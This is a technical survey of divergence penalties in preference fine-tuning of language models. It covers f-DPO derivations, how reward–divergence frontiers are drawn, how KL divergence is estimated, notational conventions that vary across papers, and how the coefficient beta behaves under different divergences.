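# Comparing divergence penalties in language-model fine-tuning: how reward, diversity and calibration are measured

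## Fine-tuning with a divergence penalty

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language-model training in which developers adjust the model to give more of the responses people prefer. The model has already learned from a large body of text and then, usually, from example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Developers freeze one copy of this model as the reference model and continue training another, called the policy, which is treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y|x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The training objective is a reward, which scores how good a response is, minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

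The penalty is used because the reward is only an estimate, learned from a limited number of human judgements. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain that the reward model has to generalize beyond its data, and that the policy can move into regions where the reward model is wrong, so the score rises while real quality falls.

Most systems use the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the penalty, which is one of many ways to measure how far apart two distributions are. Researchers have tried others and compared them on reward, output diversity, and calibration, meaning how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. These comparisons are easy to misread because papers that use the term "f-divergences" do not all replace the same part of the method.

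### From pairwise choices to a reward

People find it hard to give a response an absolute score and fairly easy to say which of two is better, so the data consist of comparisons. In the pipeline that Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, each record holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to these records with the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice, which dates from 1952:

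$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt, and the main derivation below depends on this.

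With a reward in hand, fine-tuning looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $D$ is the training divergence, the one that the objective penalizes, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight against the reward.

### The f-divergences

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, strictly convex around 1, and average it under the second distribution:

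$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)\right].$$

Let $u$ be the ratio. A response with $u=1$ has kept its old probability, one with $u=2$ has doubled it, and one with $u$ near 0 has lost almost all of it. The function $f$ assigns a penalty to each ratio, and its derivative $f'$ gives the rate at which the penalty changes as the response's probability increases. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists the common choices of $f$ as follows; the last column shows how $f'$ behaves as $u$ approaches 0.

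| Divergence | $f(u)$ | $f'(u)$ | $f'(u)$ as $u\to 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $u\log u$ | $\log u + 1$ | $-\infty$ |
| Forward KL | $-\log u$ | $-1/u$ | $-\infty$ |
| Jensen–Shannon | $u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$ | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | $-\infty$ |
| Alpha, $0<\alpha<1$ | $\frac{u^{1-\alpha}-(1-\alpha)u-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$ | $\frac{1-u^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$ | $-\infty$ |
| Chi-squared | $(u-1)^2$ | $2(u-1)$ | $-2$ |
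| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | $\tfrac12$ above 1, $-\tfrac12$ below | $-\tfrac12$ |

The alpha family runs from reverse KL to forward KL. At the reverse KL end, $f'$ tends to $\log u$, whereas the table lists $\log u + 1$. Adding a multiple of $u-1$ to $f$ shifts $f'$ by a constant but does not change the divergence, because $u$ averages to 1 under the reference model.

Reverse KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, an average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. Forward KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, an average of the opposite log-ratio over the reference model's outputs. Who does the averaging matters a good deal. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model splits nearly all its probability between A and B, and two policies depart from it in different ways (natural logarithms throughout):

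| | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that drops B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 | 0.38 |
| Policy that takes up C | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.49 | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

When the policy drops B, the probability of B falls by a factor of about 50, a log-ratio of 3.9. Forward KL weights that log-ratio by the reference model's probability, 0.495, which adds 1.93 to the total. Reverse KL weights it by the policy's probability, 0.01, so losing B barely changes the total. When the policy takes up C, the log-ratio is again 3.9 in size, but reverse KL now applies the large weight, 0.49, and forward KL the small one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) states the rule that forward KL penalizes too little probability where the reference model has support, and reverse KL discourages outputs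 that the reference model finds unlikely. Jensen–Shannon, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, has nearly the same value for these policies.

So the two KL directions rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders, with no training involved.

### From the optimality condition to the f-DPO loss

Reinforcement learning maximizes the objective directly by sampling responses, scoring them with the reward model and updating the policy. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) for the reverse KL penalty, which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues extended DPO to other f-divergences in a method called f-DPO.

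The argument begins by asking what the best policy must look like. Fix a prompt and treat the probability of each response as a separate variable. The probabilities must sum to 1, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, one number per prompt. They must not be negative, which brings in a multiplier $\mu(y)\ge 0$ for each response. In the penalty, the term for response $y$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,f(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$; on differentiating by $\pi(y)$ the factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ cancels and $f'$ of the ratio remains. At the optimum, then,

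$$r(y) - \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right) - \lambda + \mu(y) = 0 .$$

The awkward term is $\mu(y)$, because it varies from response to response. The optimality conditions also require $\mu(y)\,\pi(y)=0$, so $\mu(y)$ can differ from zero only where the policy gives a response no probability whatever. If $f'$ falls to minus infinity as the ratio goes to 0, that never happens. Removing the last sliver of probability would cost more at the margin than any finite reward could repay. Every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability, every $\mu(y)$ is zero, and what remains is

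$$r(y) - \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right) = \lambda ,$$

the same constant for every response to the prompt.

Computing $\lambda$ would mean summing over all possible responses, which nobody can do for text. A pairwise comparison makes the sum unnecessary. The Bradley–Terry model uses only $r(y_w)-r(y_l)$, both responses answer the same prompt, and so $\lambda$ appears once with each sign and drops out. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices gives the f-DPO loss:

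$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}\right)-\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right)\right].$$

For reverse KL, $f'$ is a logarithm plus 1. The 1 cancels when the rejected response's term is subtracted from the preferred response's, leaving the original DPO loss. Each response's term is $-\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ under forward KL and $\beta\log\big(2\pi/(\pi+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$ under Jensen–Shannon.

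*Beyond Reverse KL* first gives a different formula for the optimum, with a normalizing factor $1/Z(x)$ in front. That form is correct for reverse KL, because subtracting a constant inside an exponential is the same as dividing by a constant outside it. In general, the constant has to stay inside the inverse of $f'$, as Wu and colleagues write it, $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(f')^{-1}\big((r-\lambda)/\beta\big)$. The theorem that Wang and colleagues later prove in *Beyond Reverse KL* uses this version.

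Total variation and chi-squared fail the test, for somewhat different reasons. The derivative of total variation takes only two values, so a ratio of 1.1 and a ratio of 100 imply the same reward, and no formula can recover one from the other. For chi-squared the derivative is a perfectly good straight line, but it stops at $-2$ when a response disappears. The optimum can therefore cut responses off completely. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) derives the exact form, which in the present notation is

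$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left[1+\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{2\beta}\right]_+ ,$$

where the plus sign replaces negative values by zero. Take two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, with rewards 1 and 0, and set $\beta=0.2$. The best policy gives everything to the better answer. It would do the same if the worse answer had a reward of 0.1, or of $-50$. The f-DPO formula returns a reward gap of 0.8 in all of these cases, because it has lost the term $\mu(y)$.

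One fix is to add a reverse KL term to the chi-squared penalty, as *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) does. The logarithm in the KL term makes the slope at zero infinite again, so the reward can again be recovered from the policy. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) later found the exact condition. If $f$ is continuous, and its derivative is continuous at positive ratios and has a limit at zero, then the derivation works if and only if that limit is minus infinity. $f$ doesn't have to be convex, and they train a model with the non-convex $f(u)=\tfrac12(\log u)^2$.

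The derivation assumes an exact optimum over all possible responses, but the loss uses only the two responses in each record. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that if the policy sends the probability of $y_l$ to zero and holds that of $y_w$ at any fixed positive value, the loss on that pair goes to its minimum whatever the reference model was. The steep slope at zero, which makes the derivation work, also permits this. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. "Trained with forward KL" is thus an accurate description of the loss, but how far the finished model has moved from its reference, by forward KL or any other measure, has to be measured separately.

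### Penalizing departure and fitting a target

Changing $f$ in the penalty changes which policy is best. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with rewards 1 and 0, if $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.88 under a reverse KL penalty, 0.81 under forward KL, and 0.75 under chi-squared. These differences would remain even with perfect optimization.

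With a reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled to sum to 1, so probability grows exponentially with reward. For forward KL, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(\Lambda - r)$, where the constant $\Lambda$ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Probability then grows in inverse proportion to $\Lambda - r$. GX-Chen and colleagues stress a limitation of both penalties: two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, so a correct but rare answer stays rare relative to a correct and common one.

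In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) use the f-divergence as the training objective instead of as a penalty. They first define a target distribution $p$ for the finished model. For a rule such as "no curse words", $p$ is the original model's distribution with every offending text removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. For a numerical reward, $p$ can be the exponential formula just given. Their method, f-DPG, then trains the policy to minimize $D_f(\pi\|p)$. It samples from the policy and uses $-f'(\pi/p)$ as the reward, so outputs to which the policy gives too little probability relative to $p$ score higher. The choice of $f$ changes how training weighs the remaining errors but doesn't change $p$. If the policy is flexible enough to match $p$ exactly, every divergence is minimized there, so in the example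 with two answers each would end at 0.88.

| | f-DPO | f-DPG |
|---|---|---|
| The divergence compares the policy with | the reference model | a target distribution |
| Another $f$ changes | the optimum itself | how training approaches a fixed optimum |
| With perfect optimization and a fully flexible policy, different $f$ give | different policies | the same policy |

The two uses are easy to confuse because for reverse KL they coincide. Let $\pi^*$ be the exponential optimum and $Z$ its normalizing constant. Expanding the logarithm in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ gives an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states in full:

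$$\beta\log Z - \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

Since $\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, maximizing reward under a reverse KL penalty is equivalent to fitting $\pi^*$ by reverse KL. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this equivalence by treating the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes that the equivalence still involves two distinct divergences, one measured from the reference model and one from the target.

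The equivalence does not hold when the penalty is forward KL instead of reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary rewards, the gradient of the objective with a forward KL penalty is not the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because a model fitted with it tends to settle on one peak of the target, and forward KL "mass-covering" because a model fitted with it spreads over all the peaks. The proof weakens the popular argument that these descriptions also apply to penalties. They describe fitting with a model too simple to match the target. When GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a two-peaked target, both behaviours appeared; with a flexible distribution, both divergences recovered the two peaks. A forward KL penalty may still preserve variety in a language model, but neither the textbook descriptions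 nor an f-DPG experiment establishes that it does.

A loss can include a convex function without introducing a new penalty. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) builds a family of preference losses from a generator function and proves that they all have the same optimum as ordinary DPO, whereas in f-DPO the optimum depends on the choice of $f$.

### Conventions that differ between papers

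Alpha-divergences are the easiest to misread because papers number them differently. Wang and colleagues number them so that $\alpha=0$ is reverse KL and $\alpha=1$ is forward KL. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), which uses alpha-divergences to fit a target made of verified correct answers, has forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1. Its generator is the same function with $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ exchanged, so $\alpha=0.3$ in one paper is $\alpha=0.7$ in the other. Whether a statement such as "low alpha gives more diversity" is true can therefore depend on the numbering.

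Reverse KL averages over the policy in both f-DPO and f-DPG, but the other distribution is the reference model in f-DPO and the target in f-DPG, so "forward KL" names two different quantities. The order of the arguments doesn't reliably show the direction, because Wang and colleagues put the policy first in their main objective but the reference model first in the formula for one of their reinforcement-learning baselines.

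The usual definition of the Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, so it cannot exceed $\log 2$. Wang and colleagues and Go and colleagues both tabulate a generator that gives the sum instead, with a maximum of $2\log 2$. The 0.38 in the numerical example above is the sum, and the usual definition gives 0.19. Wang and colleagues return to the average in their appendix on calibration. Chi-squared definitions also differ by a factor of two, with $(u-1)^2$ in *Beyond Reverse KL* and $\tfrac12(u-1)^2$ in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Rescaling $f$ has the same effect on the objective as rescaling $\beta$. Some authors also invert the coefficient. Wu and colleagues, for example, multiply the divergence by $1/\eta$, so a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty.

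## How a reward–divergence frontier is drawn

Researchers compare fine-tuning methods by plotting each trained policy as a point, with its divergence from the reference model on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. The reference model has zero divergence. Reward alone is a poor basis for comparison because most methods can increase it by letting the policy move further from the reference model.

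One policy Pareto-dominates another if it has at least as much reward and no more divergence, and is strictly better on one of the two. The frontier consists of the policies that no other policy in the comparison dominates. For example, if four policies have divergences of 2, 5, 6 and 9 and rewards of 0.80, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.95, the policy at 6 is off the frontier because the policy at 5 has more reward and less divergence. If one method's frontier is above another's at every divergence, it is the better choice, but if the frontiers cross, the choice depends on how much divergence the developer will accept.

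An exact optimum of the training objective always lies on the frontier if the plot uses the training divergence. A policy with more reward at the same divergence would score higher on the objective, which is reward minus $\beta$ times divergence, and this would contradict the optimality of the first policy. The argument fails when the plot uses a different divergence, and the ranking of policies can then depend on which divergence is plotted.

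Trained policies are only roughly optimal, and their measured rewards are noisy. Because a frontier keeps only the best points, noise raises it more for a method with more points on the plot, even if its runs are no better. Suppose a method's runs are all equally good and chance gives their measured rewards a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the best of 4 runs will look about 0.02 better than it is, and the best of 20 will look nearly 0.04 better.

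### Sweeps and checkpoints

Researchers can get the points in two ways. In a sweep, they train a separate policy for each of several values of $\beta$ and evaluate each one at the end. Alternatively, they save checkpoints along a single run and evaluate every checkpoint, which takes much less compute.

The two methods can give different curves even without noise. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A with reward 0 and B and C with reward 1 each, and B starts out three times as likely as C. Under a reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps B and C in their original ratio for any $\beta$. Gradient ascent changes that ratio because it changes each answer's log-probability score in proportion to how likely the answer already is, so B's score initially rises three times as fast as C's.

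| | A | B | C | Reward | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Optimum at $\beta=0.38$ | 0.10 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Checkpoint of a run without a penalty | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The checkpoint has the same reward as the optimum but a higher divergence, so the optimum dominates it. A run with a penalty would eventually reach the optimum for its $\beta$, but its earlier checkpoints need not be optimal for any $\beta$. A sweep over $\beta$ can also produce suboptimal points if every run has the same number of training steps, because a policy with a small $\beta$ must move further from the reference policy and may run out of steps first.

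Rafailov and colleagues combined the two methods in their 2023 DPO paper. They trained models to write positive film reviews, varied the penalty strength between runs, evaluated each run at intervals, and plotted reward against reverse KL. They compared DPO mainly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this kind of fine-tuning. DPO's frontier lay above PPO's, even when PPO used the true reward.

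Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent sweep in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, comparing PPO with KLQ, a new algorithm that learns the expected reward, net of the KL penalty, after each possible next token and derives the policy from those values. They fine-tuned billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and to answer in single-turn dialogues, varying the coefficient of the reverse KL penalty. They then plotted each run's final score from a learned reward model, on held-out prompts, against its KL from the reference model. The curves for the two algorithms were very similar. Reward did not rise steadily with KL, which Brown and colleagues attributed to noise in training. They drew the curves by smoothing across runs, so the plot shows typical results at each KL rather than the best ones. Each run took about five hours on four GPUs, and they lacked the computing power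 for many repeats.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response, so researchers must estimate it. The obvious way to estimate reverse KL is to sample responses from the policy, calculate $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each, and take the average. This naive log-ratio estimator is unbiased, but many individual log-ratios are negative, so the average of a small sample can be negative even though the true KL never is.

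Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described a remedy that is now in wide use. For a response sampled from the policy, let $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$. The average of $\rho$ over the policy's responses is 1, because the reference model's probabilities sum to 1. The quantity $\rho-1$ therefore averages zero, and adding it to the log-ratio leaves the expected value alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-\log\rho + (\rho-1)\big].$$

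Every sample is now at least zero, since $\log\rho\le\rho-1$. The variance falls because $\rho-1$ is low when $-\log\rho$ is high, so their errors partly cancel. The same trick works for any f-divergence:

$$D_f = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(\rho) - f'(1)(\rho-1)\big].$$

The subtracted term contains the slope of $f$ at 1. A convex function with $f(1)=0$ never falls below its tangent at 1, so again no sampled value is negative. Because $\rho$ is the inverse of the ratio $u$ used to define the f-divergences, the two KL generators are swapped, so $f(\rho)=-\log\rho$ gives reverse KL and $f(\rho)=\rho\log\rho$ gives forward KL.

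Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with equal widths and different means. The table gives each estimator's standard deviation for a single sample, divided by the true KL. The last row extends his test to a larger KL, using the exact variance formulas for normal distributions.

| True KL | Naive log-ratio | Lower-variance estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 1.42 |
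| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.5 |

At a KL of 0.005, reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value takes 40,000 samples with the naive estimator and about 200 with the lower-variance one. At 0.5 this advantage has nearly disappeared, and above about 0.63, in this example, the naive estimator has the lower variance because $\rho$ is occasionally very large. Schulman also tried half the squared log-ratio, which is biased by only 0.2% at a KL of 0.005 but by 25% at 0.5.

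Frontier plots cover KLs of 10 or 20, far outside the range where the k3 estimator helps. Software avoids this problem by applying the estimator to one token at a time. The KL between two distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the KLs between their next-token distributions, and each of these is usually small. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* documents a function for the token-level estimate, with a warning that it is unbiased only if the tokens came from the distribution the code treats as the sampling distribution. If the tokens came from another distribution, the result is still non-negative and looks like a divergence, but it doesn't estimate the KL in either direction.

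*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces part of a random sample with its exact average. For a language model, this can mean summing over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token.

Forward KL is harder to estimate from the policy's own samples, and algebraic corrections don't help much. The earlier policy that lowered B's probability from 0.495 to 0.01 has a forward KL of 1.59, nearly all of it from B, for which $\rho$ is 49.5. In a batch of 25 samples from this policy, B fails to appear 78% of the time, and the tangent-corrected estimate is then 0.15 or less. If B appears once, the estimate jumps to about 5.9, so although the estimator is unbiased, a batch of this size almost never gives an estimate close to 1.59.

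This failure is worst in the cases that forward KL is meant to detect. Sampling from the reference model solves it, because B then makes up about half of the samples and each occurrence adds a log-ratio of 3.9. Since the reference model never changes, researchers can generate these samples once and score them under every policy they plot.

### f-DPO against PPO on film reviews

The first comparison of divergences within DPO used the same film-review task. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a 2019 language model, on reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB). The reward came from SiEBERT, a separate model trained to classify sentiment. They ran f-DPO with $\beta=0.1$ for every divergence, although the strength of the penalty at a given $\beta$ differs between divergences. For PPO they tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3.

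Wang and colleagues used two versions of PPO. The algorithm samples responses, scores them, and compares each score with the prediction of a learned value function. It then makes outputs more likely if they did better than predicted and less likely if they did worse. The first version, "PPO (reward)", follows the usual practice, also used in the KLQ study, of subtracting the divergence penalty from the reward of each sampled output. Training was unstable with forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties, so they added "PPO (loss)", in which the PPO update uses only the reward and a separate gradient-descent term reduces the divergence.

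They attribute the instability to the scale of the penalties. If the reference model finds an output 20 times as likely as the policy does, the penalty is $20\log 20$, or about 60, under forward KL and about 10.5 under Jensen–Shannon. Under reverse KL it is about −3, which adds to the reward. Such penalties make it hard for a value function to predict the reward net of the penalty. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models with Human Preferences* (Wang, 2025), the first author's dissertation, includes histograms of the penalty per token during training. Their axis extends to 0.4 for reverse KL, 15,000 for forward KL and 30,000 for Jensen–Shannon.

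Judging from the formulas, a second problem would remain even if all the penalties were small. PPO treats the penalized reward as a fixed number and makes heavily penalized outputs rarer. Under forward KL, the penalty on a sampled output is $\beta\rho\log\rho$, which is largest for outputs the policy has almost stopped producing. For the dropped answer B it is $193\beta$, so PPO makes B rarer still, which raises $\rho$ and the penalty. Following the actual gradient of forward KL would instead give B a *bonus* of $\beta\rho$, or $49.5\beta$. Jensen–Shannon has the same problem wherever $\rho$ is above 1. Reverse KL doesn't, because its penalty $-\beta\log\rho$ is already a bonus for outputs that the policy produces less often than the reference model does.

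PPO (loss) avoids this because it differentiates the divergence itself, and the resulting gradient pushes B back up. It did better than PPO (reward) for forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha-divergences, as one would expect from either explanation. PPO (reward) is therefore a weak baseline for these penalties, and f-DPO's lead over it is weak evidence that f-DPO is better.

f-DPO also came out ahead of PPO (loss). In every panel of the figure, Wang and colleagues found more reward at a given divergence with f-DPO than with either kind of PPO, and they describe f-DPO as more "divergence-efficient". The result is more impressive in one respect than it looks, because PPO trained directly on the classifier's true reward while f-DPO learned from pairwise preferences.

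The f-DPO curves are harder to interpret. PPO was run with four coefficients but f-DPO with only one $\beta$, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how one $\beta$ produces a whole curve. The points probably come from checkpoints along the run, since the code came from the original DPO study. If so, an f-DPO curve shows how reward and divergence changed during one training run, not what a developer would get by changing $\beta$.

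The axis labels in Wang's dissertation are readable and show that each panel plots the divergence its own models were trained with. Alpha here runs from 0 (reverse KL) to 1 (forward KL), and predictive entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over outputs.

| Training and plotted divergence | Horizontal axis | Marked rewards | Entropy of f-DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0 to 20 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 3.66 |
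| Jensen–Shannon | 0 to 20 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 3.75 |
| Alpha = 0.3 | 0 to 12 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 4.03 |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 0 to 12 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 4.07 |
| Alpha = 0.7 | 0 to 12 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 4.09 |
| Forward KL | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 4.12 |

Each panel compares f-DPO with PPO under one divergence. The panels cannot be used to compare divergences with each other, because forward KL and reverse KL measure different quantities, and 5 units of one are not equivalent to 5 units of the other. For example, the panels cannot show that reverse KL gets the most reward per unit of divergence.

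The Jensen–Shannon axis runs to 20, but with the generator that Wang and colleagues tabulate, this divergence cannot exceed $2\log 2$, about 1.39. The plotted values therefore can't be Jensen–Shannon divergences between distributions over whole responses. They might be sums over tokens, each of which can contribute up to 1.39. Such a sum is a valid measure of departure, but unlike the sum for KL, it doesn't equal the divergence between whole responses. The values might instead be sample estimates, which have no upper limit because a single response with a huge $\rho$ can outweigh all the others. The ordering of f-DPO and PPO within the panel may hold in either case, but the numbers on the axis can't be read as values of the divergence in its label.

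### The choice of reward measure

The vertical axis is unusually trustworthy for the film-review task, because the task is defined as getting a high score from the classifier. Dialogue has no such known reward, so researchers use the score of a learned reward model, accuracy on held-out preferences, or the judgments of another language model. A policy can raise its reward-model score without improving. The best divergence can also differ depending on which measure is used.

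Wang and colleagues found that preference accuracy and GPT-4 comparisons ranked reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon differently. They fine-tuned the open model Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Reverse KL had the highest preference accuracy, 67.19%, and Jensen–Shannon was just behind at 66.80%. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions where GPT-4 compares the models' answers, the Jensen–Shannon model won 15.0% of comparisons, the reverse KL model won 7.5%, and the rest were ties.

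Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model ranks the response people preferred above the other. In DPO implementations, a pair usually counts as correct if training raised the probability of the preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. This test doesn't require the model to write anything, whereas MT-Bench scores the model's own responses to questions unlike the training data. A policy could easily learn to rank the responses it is given well and still generate poor ones, or the reverse.

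But neither difference is reliable enough to need much explanation. All the accuracies in the study match multiples of 1/256 after rounding, which suggests a test of 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL got 172 right and Jensen–Shannon 171. The GPT-4 percentages are consistent with 160 verdicts, of which 24 favored Jensen–Shannon, 12 favored reverse KL and 124 were ties. If the two models were equally good and the verdicts independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Wang's dissertation recommends Jensen–Shannon as the first choice, partly because GPT-4 preferred it and partly because its responses were more varied, but the GPT-4 result is only weak evidence in its favor.

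GPT-4's verdicts on f-DPO against PPO (loss) are more lopsided, although ties again dominate:

| Divergence in both methods | f-DPO wins | Tie | PPO (loss) wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 25.0% | 71.2% | 3.8% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 36.9% | 60.6% | 2.5% |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 22.2% | 71.5% | 6.3% |
| Forward KL | 21.2% | 72.5% | 6.2% |

GPT-4's verdicts are better evidence for f-DPO than the film-review curves because they don't depend on an estimate of divergence. But they leave out the frontier's horizontal axis, which is how far each model had moved from its reference. An answer can also win without being very good. When asked about the central dogma of molecular biology, the f-DPO model with the Jensen–Shannon penalty gave a partly correct explanation and then repeated one sentence about ribosomes over and over. GPT-4 noted the repetition but still preferred this answer to PPO's, which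 was shorter and less accurate.

Judges can also distinguish methods that look equal on a frontier. When Brown and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to compare the KLQ and PPO models, KLQ had the higher win rate at every penalty coefficient on both datasets, although the two algorithms had nearly the same frontier when scored by the reward model. The comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, judged in both orders, and the reported intervals are wide even at a confidence level of 80%. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ may generalize better than PPO. It is equally possible that the win rates reflect a quality that the reward model doesn't measure. A frontier with reward-model scores on its vertical axis cannot distinguish these explanations.

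## What the coefficient beta means under different divergences

Wang and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for every divergence in their film-review experiment. Because $\beta$ multiplies a different function each time, the same value can keep a policy much closer to its reference model under one divergence than under another.

### One beta, three policies

Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. At the optimum, $r-\beta f'(u)$ has the same value for both outputs, where $u$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Subtracting one from the other gives

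$$f'(u_{\text{better}})-f'(u_{\text{worse}})=\frac{1}{\beta},$$

which is 10 when $\beta=0.1$. If the worse output keeps probability $q$, then $u_{\text{worse}}=2q$ and $u_{\text{better}}=2(1-q)$, and each divergence gives one equation for $q$.

| Training divergence | Equation at $\beta=0.1$ | Worse output keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\log\frac{1-q}{q}=10$ | 0.0045% |
| Forward KL | $\frac{1}{2q}-\frac{1}{2(1-q)}=10$ | 4.75% |
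| Jensen–Shannon, as f-DPO defines it | $\log\frac{(1-q)(1+2q)}{q(3-2q)}=10$ | 0.0015% |

Forward KL leaves the worse output about 1,000 times as much probability as reverse KL does, because the slope of its penalty, $f'$, falls faster as an output's probability approaches zero. Under forward KL, $f'$ falls like $-1/u$, so halving $\beta$ roughly halves the worse output's probability, to 2.4%. Under reverse KL, $f'$ falls only like $\log u$, so halving $\beta$ roughly squares that probability, to 0.0000002%. Jensen–Shannon also has a logarithmic slope near zero, and for any small $\beta$ it gives the worse output about a third of the probability that reverse KL does.

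If a study fixes $\beta=0.1$ and finds more variety under forward KL, the reason may simply be that forward KL is a stronger penalty at that value.

### Matching the curvature

Part of the mismatch is a simple scale factor. If the policy has hardly moved, every ratio $u$ is near 1, and any smooth f-divergence is approximately

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\approx\frac{f''(1)}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(u-1)^2\big].$$

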